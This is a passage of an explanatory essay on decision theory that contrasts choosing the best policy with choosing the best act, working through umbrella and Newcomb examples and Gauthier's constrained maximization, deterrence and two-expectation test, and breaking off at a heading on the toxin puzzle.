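# Choosing a policy or choosing an act: Gauthier, Meacham and updateless decision theory

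## When the best policy and the best act come apart

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. The standard method, act selection, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility given what the agent believes at the moment of choice. The alternative uses policies, which are rules that specify what to do in each situation the agent might face or after each observation it might make. Under this method, called policy selection, the agent finds the policy that is best as a whole and then does what it prescribes in the current situation.

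In 1986, the philosopher David Gauthier proposed a theory that evaluates something larger than a single act, and he revised it in 1994. The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed another in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), and Wei Dai proposed a third in online posts of 2009 and 2010. For most everyday decisions, it makes no difference whether the agent uses one of these theories or evaluates each act separately. The exceptions are mainly cases where somebody predicts what the agent will do.

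### Expected utility and updating

The agent's credences are its degrees of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Its utilities measure how much it values each possible outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its credence that the act will lead to that outcome, and adds up the results.

Suppose a walker has credence 0.36 that it will rain. She values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 8 in any weather, and getting soaked at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 0 = 6.4. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she should take it.

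Observations change credences. An agent normally updates by conditional probability: after observing *o*, its credence in a claim *h* becomes

cr(*h* | *o*) = cr(*h* and *o*) / cr(*o*).

The credences on the right-hand side are the agent's prior, which it held before the observation. An *ex ante* evaluation is made from the standpoint before the observation.

Suppose the walker now hears a weather forecast before she leaves. Her prior probabilities are 0.30 that rain is forecast and it rains, 0.10 that rain is forecast and it stays dry, 0.06 that dry weather is forecast and it rains, and 0.54 that dry weather is forecast and it stays dry. After a forecast of rain, her credence in rain rises from 0.36 to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, so leaving the umbrella is worth 2.5 and taking it is worth 8. After a dry forecast, her credence falls to 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10, so leaving the umbrella is worth 9 and taking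 it is still worth 8.

### Why the best policy normally consists of the best acts

The walker could also settle the matter the night before, by choosing among policies. There are four of them, since she can take or leave the umbrella after either forecast. The *ex ante* expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each forecast:

EU(policy) = 0.4 × EU(her act after a forecast of rain) + 0.6 × EU(her act after a dry forecast).

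Taking the umbrella if the forecast is rain and leaving it if the forecast is dry gives 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.6, the highest total of the four policies. She would have picked the same acts if she had waited for the forecast, updated and then chosen.

The best policy agrees with the best act after each forecast because her act after a forecast of rain affects only the first term of the sum, and her act after a dry forecast affects only the second. She can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 shrink the terms but do not change which act is best in each.

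Statisticians know this result well. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, define a decision rule, or policy, as a map from data to acts, and note that the best rule by a single prior remains best once the data are in. Their framework assumes that the agent can follow one rule after some observations and a different rule after the rest, and that the chance of each observation depends on the state of the world and not on the rule the agent has chosen. The result has a small exception for observations with prior credence zero. These contribute nothing to the sum, so the best policy can prescribe any act there, even a foolish one.

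The result also requires a single prior. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study agents who hold a set of probability distributions and choose the act with the best worst case. Suppose such an agent knows that two coin tosses are each fair but has no idea how the second depends on the first. Before the first toss, the agent would accept a bet that wins $3 if the second toss lands heads and loses $1 if it lands tails, because the expected gain is $1. Once the agent has seen the first toss, the chance of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1, so the worst case is a loss of $1 and the agent declines. Grünwald and Halpern point out that this reversal cannot happen with a single distribution. The disagreements that concern Gauthier, Meacham and Dai have a different source, since they arise even with a single, precise prior.

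### How a prediction joins the terms

Suppose the walker has a neighbour who knows her habits perfectly and disapproves of people who carry umbrellas. When the forecast is dry, the neighbour offers her a lift worth 5 extra units, but only if the neighbour predicts that she would leave her umbrella at home if the forecast were rain. The neighbour is a predictor, meaning someone who predicts the agent's choice and acts on that prediction.

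| After a forecast of rain | After a dry forecast | Expected utility, no neighbour | Expected utility with the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | leave | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| take | take | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| leave | leave | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| leave | take | 5.8 | 8.8 |

The best policy is now to leave the umbrella at home every day. On a morning when rain is forecast and no lift is on offer, taking the umbrella is still worth 8 and leaving it is still worth 2.5, but following the best policy means leaving it.

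The two terms of the sum are no longer independent, because the neighbour responds to what the walker does after a forecast of rain, and that response affects her payoff after a dry forecast. Leaving the umbrella at home on rainy-forecast mornings lowers the term for those mornings by 0.4 × 5.5 = 2.2 and raises the term for the others by 0.6 × 5 = 3. This dependence does not guarantee a conflict. If the lift were worth less than about 3.7 units, the gain would be smaller than the loss, and the best policy would again consist of the acts that are best after updating.

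### Causal and evidential decision theory

Prediction also raises the question of which credences an agent should use to calculate an act's expected utility. The two main answers are evidential decision theory (EDT), which evaluates an act by what choosing it would indicate, and causal decision theory (CDT), which evaluates an act by what it would cause. Gibbard and Harper (1981) gave an early statement of the causal approach in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. On their account, the agent considers, for each act, what would happen if it performed that act.

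Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, locate the difference in a single factor. Let *s* stand for a state of the world that the act does not causally affect, such as the weather or the contents of a closed box. If the act *a* and the state *s* together fix the outcome, the two formulas are:

EDT: EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*s* | *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

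CDT: EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*)

The sums run over all the states. EDT weights each state by the agent's credence in it conditional on performing *a*, while CDT uses the agent's unconditional credence. After an observation, the agent updates on it before applying either formula. Once the walker has heard the forecast, taking an umbrella is no evidence about the weather, so the walker's conditional and unconditional credences are equal and the theories agree.

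### Newcomb's problem

The best policy and the best act differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either box B alone ("one-boxing") or both box A and box B ("two-boxing"). Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. For simplicity, each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

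An agent who follows EDT treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

It takes one box, and at these stakes it would do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, as Barnett notes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*.

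An agent who follows CDT reasons that its choice cannot change what is already in the box. Let *p* be its credence that box B is full:

- one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever the value of *p*. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis (1981) defended two-boxing by arguing that, whether or not the million is there, the agent has no choice about taking it and controls only the extra thousand.

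In this version the agent sees nothing that could tell it whether box B is full, so its policy contains just one act. Even so, the best policy and the best act can differ according to CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) observe in *Functional Decision Theory* that before the prediction, an agent who follows CDT would gladly commit irrevocably to one-boxing, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. After the prediction, the same agent calculates that two-boxing is better. An agent who follows EDT favours one-boxing at both times.

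### The transparent version

If both boxes are transparent, EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does. Suppose the agent sees $1,000,000 in box B. Its credence that the box is full is now 1, and remains 1 conditional on either choice, so cr(*s* | *a*) and cr(*s*) no longer differ. On both theories, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking two is worth $1,001,000. If the agent sees that box B is empty, the values are $0 and $1,000.

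Everitt and colleagues describe a variant, "Newcomb with Looking", in which the agent may inspect the opaque box before it chooses. An EDT agent declines to look because it knows that it would take both boxes after seeing the contents. With the 99% predictor above, it expects $990,000 if it doesn't look and $11,000 if it does, so it values not looking at $979,000. A CDT agent is indifferent, since it will take both boxes anyway.

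Which policy is best depends on exactly what the predictor responds to, and authors differ on this. Under the simplest rule, she fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will one-box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why that rule can fail to define a problem. An agent could resolve to one-box if box B is empty and to two-box if it is full. Whatever the predictor forecasts, she then makes the forecast false by filling the box or leaving it empty, so nobody could reliably predict what this agent will do.

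Yudkowsky and Soares, like MacDermott and colleagues, avoid the difficulty with a conditional rule. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would one-box *on seeing that box B is full*. Her decision doesn't depend on what the agent would do on seeing it empty. Below, this is the standard version of transparent Newcomb.

In Meacham's version, the predictor instead responds to whether the agent will take one box at all, and Meacham excludes agents whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible. If an agent would one-box on seeing a full box and two-box on seeing an empty one, either prediction would come true, and Meacham stipulates that the predictor then leaves the box empty. So only an agent who would one-box whatever it sees can expect the million.

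The table gives the expected winnings of each policy. The figures for the standard version are calculated for a predictor that is 99% accurate about what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Those for Meacham's version are calculated for a predictor that makes no mistakes, to keep the numbers simple.

| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Standard version | Meacham's version |
|---|---|---|---|
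| one box | one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | $990,010 | $1,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $10,010 | excluded |
| both boxes | both boxes | $11,000 | $1,000 |

In the standard version, the best policy is to take one box if box B is full and both boxes if it is empty. Its $10 advantage over always taking one box comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and the agent can at least collect the $1,000. In Meacham's version, by contrast, the best policy is to take one box even when the agent can see that box B is empty.

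The standard version also shows where the terms fail to separate. For any policy,

EU(policy) = cr(full | policy) × (payoff of its act on seeing B full) + cr(empty | policy) × (payoff of its act on seeing B empty).

The prediction changes the weights in this case, whereas the neighbour's prediction in the umbrella case changed a payoff. If the agent switches from one-boxing to two-boxing on seeing a full box, the payoff in the full-box term rises by $1,000, but its weight falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The predictor ignores what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, so that act affects neither weight, and the best policy and the best act agree there.

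This comparison is necessarily *ex ante*. MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing among whole policies does not help an agent who has already updated on what it sees. Once the agent is certain that box B is full, it expects the million under every policy, so policies that prescribe two-boxing are worth $1,000 more. To arrive at one-boxing, the agent must rank policies by its prior and then act on that ranking, even though it now knows what is in the boxes.

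Decision theorists disagree about whether that is reasonable. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that two-boxing is rational in the transparent problem because it guarantees the agent $1,000 more than one-boxing would, whatever the boxes contain. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that agents who reason this way will nearly always find box B empty. Both sides have the arithmetic right. The $1,000 is the difference between the two acts when the contents of the box are held constant, and the $979,010 is the difference between the best policy and the policy of always two-boxing. They disagree about whether the best policy or the best act determines what is rational when the policy prescribes a different act.

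## Gauthier's first proposal: choosing a disposition to cooperate

David Gauthier sided with following the best policy, and he argued for it by considering agreements between people. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to derive moral constraints from the rational pursuit of one's own interests. In chapter VI he answers the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. The Foole accepts that making an agreement can be rational, but doubts that keeping it is rational when breaking it would serve his interests better.

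### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Gauthier treats the Foole's question as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, who meet only once, each choose whether to cooperate (keep the agreement) or defect (break it), and neither choice affects the other. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector scores 1 and the cooperator scores 0. If both cooperate, each scores *c*, and if both defect, each scores *n*, with 1 > *c* > *n* > 0. The table shows one player's scores when *c* is 2/3 and *n* is 1/3.

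| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2/3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/3 |

A player gets 1/3 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Under act selection, both should therefore defect, which gives each of them 1/3, although each would get 2/3 if both cooperated. As Mintoff explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), the usual remedies are unavailable in this game because the players cannot bind themselves to cooperate, and neither outside enforcement nor concern for each other is strong enough to make cooperation the better act.

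Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, disagrees with critics who hold that rational cooperation in this game would contradict the logic of game theory. He interprets the scores as a player's preferences in decisions that involve no other rational agent, which leaves open how a rational player should act in the game.

Gauthier similarly distinguishes parametric choices from strategic ones. A choice is parametric when the agent treats its own behaviour as the only variable in a fixed environment. It is strategic when the agent must respond to its expectations about others, who are responding to their own expectations about the agent. Gauthier accepts ordinary utility maximization for parametric choices but proposes a different standard for strategic ones.

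### Two kinds of maximizer

A straightforward maximizer always takes the act with the highest expected utility, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with those it expects to cooperate, even when it would do better by defecting. Gauthier's full definition also requires the terms of cooperation to be roughly fair, but in this game the obvious agreement is that both players cooperate. Mintoff therefore simplifies the definition so that a constrained maximizer cooperates if and only if it expects more utility from cooperating than it would get from mutual defection.

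Suppose the agent has credence *x* that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2*x*/3, and defecting is worth *x* + (1 − *x*)/3, which is always 1/3 more. A straightforward maximizer compares the two and defects. A constrained maximizer compares the value of cooperating with 1/3, the score for mutual defection, and cooperates if *x* is above 1/2. At a credence of 0.9, it cooperates for an expected 0.6, even though defecting is worth 0.93. At a credence of 0.4, it defects.

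Constrained maximization differs from cooperating to protect a reputation. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, considers a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. A constrained maximizer who expects the other player to be one too will cooperate even in the last round, when cooperating can no longer bring any future benefit.

Mintoff finds a gap in the definition of a constrained maximizer. When two constrained maximizers meet, each will cooperate if it expects the other to, and each knows this about the other. But neither will necessarily expect the other to cooperate, so both may wait for a reason to begin. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers would close the gap, but the definition would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a separate trait that these agents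 could recognise in each other, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second. Sugden would instead have the players ask what they should do together and treat each act as part of a joint strategy.

### Choosing between the dispositions

Gauthier next imagines an agent who must decide, before playing, which kind of maximizer to be. The agent takes other people's dispositions as fixed and chooses by ordinary utility maximization. In the simplest case, dispositions are transparent, meaning that everyone can see what kind of maximizer everyone else is. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population:

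EU(straightforward) = *n*

EU(constrained) = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *n*

Nobody cooperates with a known straightforward maximizer, so it always scores *n*. A constrained maximizer scores *c* with its own kind and *n* with the rest. If half the population are constrained maximizers, a constrained maximizer's expected score is 1/2 and a straightforward maximizer's is 1/3. Constrained maximizers do better whenever they have any chance of meeting each other.

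A disposition is a policy in the sense used above, and the other player acts as a predictor. If the agent changed only its act, after the other player had decided to cooperate, its score would rise from 2/3 to 1. But the other player would never have offered to cooperate with an agent disposed to do that. McClennen describes the advantage of constraint as one of opportunity, because the constrained maximizer gains from the choices it gets to face rather than from how it makes them.

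Gauthier concludes that the disposition to constrain oneself is rational, because it has the higher expected utility, and that the cooperative choices constrained maximizers make are rational too.

### When dispositions are only partly visible

Gauthier defended an earlier version of constrained maximization in "Reason and Maximization" (1975). The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that this version tacitly assumed that agents are transparent. According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky 2006), Gauthier responded by introducing translucent agents, whose dispositions other people can judge with reasonable accuracy but not with certainty.

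The calculation for translucent agents needs two more quantities. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will mistake it for a cooperator while the straightforward maximizer sees the truth and exploits the mistake. All other meetings end in mutual defection, so both kinds of agent start from *n* and gain or lose from there:

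EU(constrained) = *n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*

EU(straightforward) = *n* + *rq*(1 − *n*)

The constrained maximizer gains *c* − *n* from each successful recognition and loses *n* each time it falls victim to a straightforward maximizer. The straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *n* from each successful exploitation. Constraint has the higher expected utility when

*p*/*q* > [(1 − *r*)*n* + *r*(1 − *n*)] / [*r*(*c* − *n*)].

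With *n* = 1/3 and *c* = 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to (*r* + 1)/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximizers, *r* | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.33 |
| close to 1 | 2 |

When constrained maximizers are rare, they need to be very good at telling each other from straightforward maximizers, because most of the people they meet would exploit them. Suppose instead that they make up half the population and *p* is 0.6. If *q* is 0.1, constraint is worth about 0.42 and straightforward maximization about 0.37. If *q* is 0.2, both are worth 0.40. If *q* is 0.3, constraint is worth about 0.38 and straightforward maximization about 0.43.

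This corrects a slip in the 1975 paper, where Gauthier argued that constraint must be better because it offers at least some chance of cooperating. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) notes that the chance must be large enough to outweigh the losses from exploitation. It adds that the players' skill at detecting dispositions must be common knowledge, a requirement Gauthier does not mention. Everyone must know how skilled each player is, know that the others know this, and so on.

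The formula also treats cooperation as a series of separate meetings between pairs. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who have all agreed not to take steroids. One of them suspects that a single rival will cheat. Under Gauthier's rule, she should cooperate with the honest athletes and defect against the suspected cheat, but she can't take steroids against only one rival.

### When everyone is choosing

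So far, *r* has been a fixed number. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (1993) asks what happens if other people's dispositions are not independent of the agent's own. Mintoff finds Gauthier's assumption inconsistent because Gauthier's agents think strategically about whether to cooperate but treat one another as part of a fixed environment when they decide what kind of agent to be.

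The assumption matters if two rational agents are choosing their dispositions at the same time. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, Gauthier's formulas give each of them these expected scores:

| | The other becomes constrained | The other becomes straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Become constrained | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Become straightforward | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Each agent does best by matching the other. An agent should choose constraint if its credence that the other will do so is above 1/5, but the other agent is in the same position, and neither can work out what to expect from the scores alone. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improves Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation, then argues that the model applies only to one actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. Franssen finds that when two rational actors confront each other, both will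 choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

Gauthier claims that a population of constrained maximizers would be stable, and these scores support this, because an agent surrounded by constrained maximizers would score lower by switching. But a population of straightforward maximizers is also stable, since the first agent to become constrained would score 0.30 instead of 0.33. The calculation therefore gives a member of a cooperative society a reason to remain constrained, but it doesn't explain how rational agents would get from general defection to general cooperation.

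Gauthier could reply that nobody literally has to choose a disposition. He calls the choice a "heuristic device" for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition maximize utility. Mintoff doubts that this helps, because the utility of having a disposition depends on other people's dispositions, and Gauthier must still say whether to hold those fixed.

### Deterrence and Newcomb's problem

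Gauthier had already applied this reasoning to nuclear threats in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). The case comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A nation can probably prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, but it wants to minimize harm, and retaliating after an attack would only add to the harm.

Suppose that peace is worth 0 to the nation, an unanswered attack −100, and an attack followed by retaliation −150. The enemy attacks with probability 0.5 if the nation does not intend to retaliate and 0.1 if it does. Intending to retaliate raises the nation's expected utility from −50 to −15. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating is worth 50 less than holding back.

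MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out Gauthier's argument as follows. Forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it maximizes expected utility. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliating must be rational as well. Gauthier adds the condition that nothing has changed except that the threat has failed, which the nation knew might happen when it formed the intention.

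Carrying out a failed threat is harder to defend than cooperating. A constrained maximizer who cooperates with another gives up a possible 1 but still scores 2/3, which is better than mutual defection. A nation that carries out a failed threat gets −150, the worst outcome. The only argument for carrying it out is that the intention was a good bet when the nation formed it. In his 1994 revision, Gauthier added another test that a commitment must pass before it is rational to honour it.

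Gauthier applied the idea to Newcomb's problem in "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor" (1989). The agent's disposition exists before the predictor makes her prediction, and it influences what the predictor puts in box B. An agent can therefore favour a disposition to one-box on purely causal grounds, just as it would favour committing in advance. On Gauthier's approach, one-boxing is then the rational act, even without a binding commitment. The same reasoning supports one-boxing when the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, a case in which EDT recommends taking both boxes.

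### Choosing again after the disposition has worked

According to MacIntosh, the philosopher Mark Vorobej accepted Gauthier's principle that an act is rational if the disposition behind it is rational, and used it to argue against him. The nation's best disposition before an attack is to retaliate if attacked, but once an attack has happened, its best disposition is to hold back. By Gauthier's principle, the rational act is then not to retaliate, and a nation that foresees this cannot rationally intend to retaliate.

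Gauthier answers that the nation has already taken the risk of failure into account. The figure of −15 includes the 10% chance of an attack, so recalculating afterwards would count the same loss twice. MacIntosh rejects this because the effects of the disposition have changed. Before the attack it might have deterred the enemy, but now it can only cause retaliation.

MacIntosh raises the same problem for cooperation in *Preference's Progress* (1991). Once the other player has read the agent's disposition and cooperated, the agent's best disposition is to defect. A fully rational agent would switch to it, and the other player, knowing this, would not cooperate. Gauthier could stipulate that dispositions are irrevocable, but MacIntosh argues that the agent would then cooperate because its disposition forces it to, which doesn't make cooperating rational.

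In *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, Dean (1997) finds this kind of objection perverse. If a policy is the best one for a situation, it can't become the wrong policy just because the situation has arisen. This is a good answer if the policy was meant to cover the whole interaction, from the reading of dispositions to the final act. It is weaker against the principle MacIntosh attacks, which requires the agent to act from whichever disposition is advantageous to adopt but doesn't specify when to judge that.

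A related objection accepts that the choice of a disposition is parametric. Straightforward maximization then governs the choice, but this shows only that having the disposition benefits the agent. The agent may have good reason to become someone who will later act irrationally, a possibility that Parfit called rational irrationality. It would also seem odd to justify constrained maximization by appealing to straightforward maximization, because constrained maximization is mistaken if straightforward maximization is correct, and the appeal provides no justification if straightforward maximization is incorrect.

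Dean replies that the two theories agree about parametric choices. Straightforward maximization can therefore be right about which disposition to choose while constrained maximization is right about choices in general. This removes the apparent contradiction, but Dean acknowledges that it does not yet show that the cooperative act is rational. To show that, he distinguishes the aim of a theory of rationality, which is to satisfy the agent's preferences, from the policy for achieving it. The rational policy is the one that best serves the aim, whether or not a straightforward maximizer would adopt it. Dean finds signs of this view in Gauthier's 1989 paper.

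### McClennen's resolute choice

McClennen tries to avoid the gap between disposition and act. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best *ex ante* and then carries it out, because having the plan affects which acts she prefers. Before a Prisoner's Dilemma between transparent players, she would most like to defect while the other cooperates, but she knows that this outcome is not available. Her alternatives are mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 2/3, and mutual defection, with a payoff of 1/3, so she plans to cooperate and prefers to do so when the time comes.

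Gauthier's constrained maximizer passes up the act with the highest expected utility, whereas McClennen's agent never acts against her preferences among the available acts. McClennen therefore thinks it may be misleading to call her a constrained maximizer, although she does not maximize her preferences over outcomes considered apart from the plan. He acknowledges that most theorists would resist letting preferences vary with context in this way, but argues that such preferences are rational where they are useful.

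MacIntosh's own solution also works through preferences, but the agent still chooses each act to maximize its utility. Before the game, a rational agent changes its preferences so that it prefers to cooperate with players who have suitable preferences of their own. Cooperating with them then maximizes its utility. Similarly, in deterrence, a nation that cares only about minimizing harm has reason to become one that prefers to retaliate.

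Gauthier moved closer to McClennen's view. Uzan-Milofsky reports that by 1993 Gauthier had abandoned several key points of *Morals by agreement*, and then used the idea of resoluteness in a new attempt to explain why cooperation is rational.

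## Gauthier's revised proposal: rational ways of deliberating

Gauthier (1994) set out his revised theory in *Assure and Threaten*, a paper about promises and threats. The paper evaluates ways of deliberating, whereas *Morals by agreement* evaluated dispositions to cooperate. A deliberative procedure is a general method for weighing reasons and settling on an act, and act selection is one such procedure. Gauthier assumes that the agent aims for its life to go as well as possible, by whatever standard it cares about, selfish or not. He then asks whether act selection is a good way to pursue that aim.

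### The two farmers

Gauthier adapts his main example from David Hume. Two neighbouring farmers, here called Ann and Ben, have crops that ripen at different times. Ann's will be ready next week and Ben's the week after. Both do better if they harvest the two farms together than if each works alone, but Ben will help Ann only if he expects her to help him in return. Gauthier gives figures for a later variant of the case, and they also fit this one:

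| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben helps and Ann returns the help | 8 | 10 |
| Ben helps and Ann does not return it | 10 | 0 |
| Each harvests alone | 5 | 9 |

Once Ben has helped, Ann gains 2 by leaving him to harvest alone. She would normally have to consider next year's harvest and her reputation, but she is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, and she has no particular feelings about Ben. Act selection therefore recommends that she not help him. Ben can work this out, so he doesn't help her either, and Ann ends up with 5 when she could have had 8.

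Ann wants to give Ben an assurance, Gauthier's term for something firmer than a statement of intention but without the moral weight of a promise. Ben is a good judge of sincerity and Ann is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will persuade him. To give one, she must intend to help him and believe that she will. But if she knows that she uses act selection, she also knows that she will have sufficient reason not to help when the time comes. She therefore cannot give the assurance sincerely.

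Ann could give a sincere assurance and later break it, since people change their minds. But she cannot choose that sequence in advance, because planning to break the assurance would make it insincere. That sequence would be worth 10 to her, while the courses of action she can choose are worth 8 and 5. Gauthier proposes that Ann's reason for helping Ben is that doing so is part of the best course of action she can choose.

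Gauthier then considers an objector who wants to keep act selection and suggests that Ann has done as well as a rational person can, though people of another sort might do better. He answers that being rational does not limit what a person can do in the way that a lack of strength or skill does. An act is possible for a rational person if she would perform it given sufficient reason, so Ann needs to ask whether she has the right view of her reasons.

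The objector also suggests that the force of a reason might change over time. What matters most when Ann gives the assurance is that helping Ben is part of the best course of action, but by the time she has to act, it is that helping would leave her worse off. But Ann can foresee this change, and if she expects the disadvantage to be decisive later, she cannot sincerely assure Ben now that she will help.

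### Why not simply become irrational?

Ann might still get Ben's help by convincing herself, falsely, that she will have sufficient reason to help him in return. Parfit described this kind of rational irrationality, and Gauthier says the objector might be Parfit. On this view, Ann's new way of deliberating is useful to her, but helping Ben remains irrational.

Gauthier traces the objection to a supposed parallel between action and belief. Beliefs aim at truth, and the procedures people use to form them, such as weighing evidence, sometimes miss it. A person can have a practical reason to acquire a useful false belief, but its usefulness does not make it true. The objector thinks that acts have a similar standard, which Gauthier calls success. An act is successful if, when the agent performs it, it is part of a life that goes as well as possible. On this view, an agent may benefit from using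 a procedure that does not aim at success, just as a person may benefit from holding a false belief, but the resulting acts will be irrational.

Gauthier sees no reason to accept that success plays this role. Agents deliberate in order to achieve their aims, so what matters to them is the overall effect of using a procedure, and this includes the acts that the procedure makes possible. Act selection would get Ann 10 once Ben had helped, but it also ensures that Ben never helps. Gauthier arrives at two principles:

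- A deliberative procedure is rational if and only if using it does most to make the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible.
- An act is rational if and only if a rational deliberative procedure adequately supports it.

An act such as helping Ben can then be rational even though the agent knows that another available act would have better consequences from that point on.

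The objector can consistently hold that rational deliberation defeats its own purpose and that sensible people should therefore avoid it. Gauthier does not dispute this, but he argues that the position is mistaken if another account of rational deliberation, which also starts from the agent's aim, does not have that result.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies to Gauthier's earlier papers and asks why the same treatment should not extend to belief. If a way of choosing is rational because it benefits the agent, a crazy way of reasoning about the world could be rational whenever it benefited the agent. Gauthier, who rejects the parallel, can answer that the truth of a belief does not depend on anyone's advantage. But this answer assumes that there is no comparable standard for individual acts, which is what the objector disputes.

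### Intentional compatibility

To specify the better procedure, Gauthier first defines intentional compatibility. An act *x* is intentionally compatible with an agent's earlier acts if the agent could have performed each of them intentionally while consciously intending to do *x*.

Ann could not have sincerely assured Ben of her help while intending to withhold it, so withholding it is incompatible with the assurance. Most plans do not restrict later choices in this way. In Gauthier's example, he buys a ticket to Boston, which he would not have done without intending to fly. Staying at home is still compatible with the purchase, because one can buy a ticket without intending to use it.

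Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, illustrates the relation with a man who is going away for ten weeks and offers someone thirty dollars now to mow his lawn while he is gone. Anyone who sincerely agrees must intend to mow the lawn, so neglecting it is incompatible with the agreement. Mintoff classes Gauthier's theory as a "commitment account", in which an intention can be a reason to act without support from the agent's desires. He also reports Sobel's complaint that such accounts make an act rational as if by magic, merely because the agent has adopted a useful intention to do it.

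Gauthier does not think that every sincere commitment should be honoured, and he rejects two simple rules before accepting a third. Under the first rule, the agent chooses the best act among those compatible with everything it has done. Suppose someone sincerely promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow, whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. The acquaintance would hardly mind if he didn't come. Breaking the promise is clearly rational, but the first rule forbids it.

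The second rule requires compatibility only with earlier acts that were rational. The promise was foolish, so it no longer restricts him. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for an object when he should have known that the owner would accept $50. The owner hands it over, and the buyer could refuse to pay without being forced to or harming his reputation. Offering so much was not rational, so under the second rule he may keep the object and pay nothing.

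Gauthier finds this plainly wrong. An owner who knew that the buyer would honour only the best offer he could have made would be unwise to deal with him at all, so a procedure that lets the buyer escape his bad bargains also loses him the good ones. Paying $100 for an object worth $120 to him leaves the buyer $20 better off than having no deal, although a better bargain would have left him $70 better off.

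The interview promise and the $100 offer are both mistakes, but only the promise leaves the agent worse off than making no commitment. Gauthier uses this difference to decide which commitments to honour.

### The two-expectation test

The resulting procedure has four steps:

1. Check whether any past act is incompatible with some of the acts now available. If none is, choose the available act with the best expected consequences.
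2. If there is such a past act, find the best available act that is compatible with what has gone before, and estimate how well life will go if one does it. This is the first expectation.
3. Estimate how well life would have gone if one had made no commitment of this kind, neither the actual one nor an alternative to it, and had then chosen the best acts available. This is the second expectation.
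4. If the first expectation is at least as high as the second, do the compatible act. If it is lower, the commitment has proved foolish, and one should choose the best of all the acts now available.

For Ann, the first expectation is 8 and the second is 5, so she helps Ben. The comparison does not include the 10 she could get by breaking her word.

The second expectation is only a benchmark, and an agent may no longer be able to achieve it. Ann cannot go back and harvest alone. When a commitment has proved foolish, the best act still available is sometimes to keep it. Gauthier imagines offering $100 on a whim for something he does not want. Once he regrets the offer, the test no longer requires him to pay, but he should pay anyway if refusing would cost him more than $100 in lost reputation.

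An agent who accepts the test must also leave acts incompatible with its commitment out of its deliberation while the commitment stands. If Ann planned to reconsider on the day and break her word if that proved best, she would already have a conditional intention to break it. Gauthier thinks this intention would make her assurance insincere.

### The toxin puzzle

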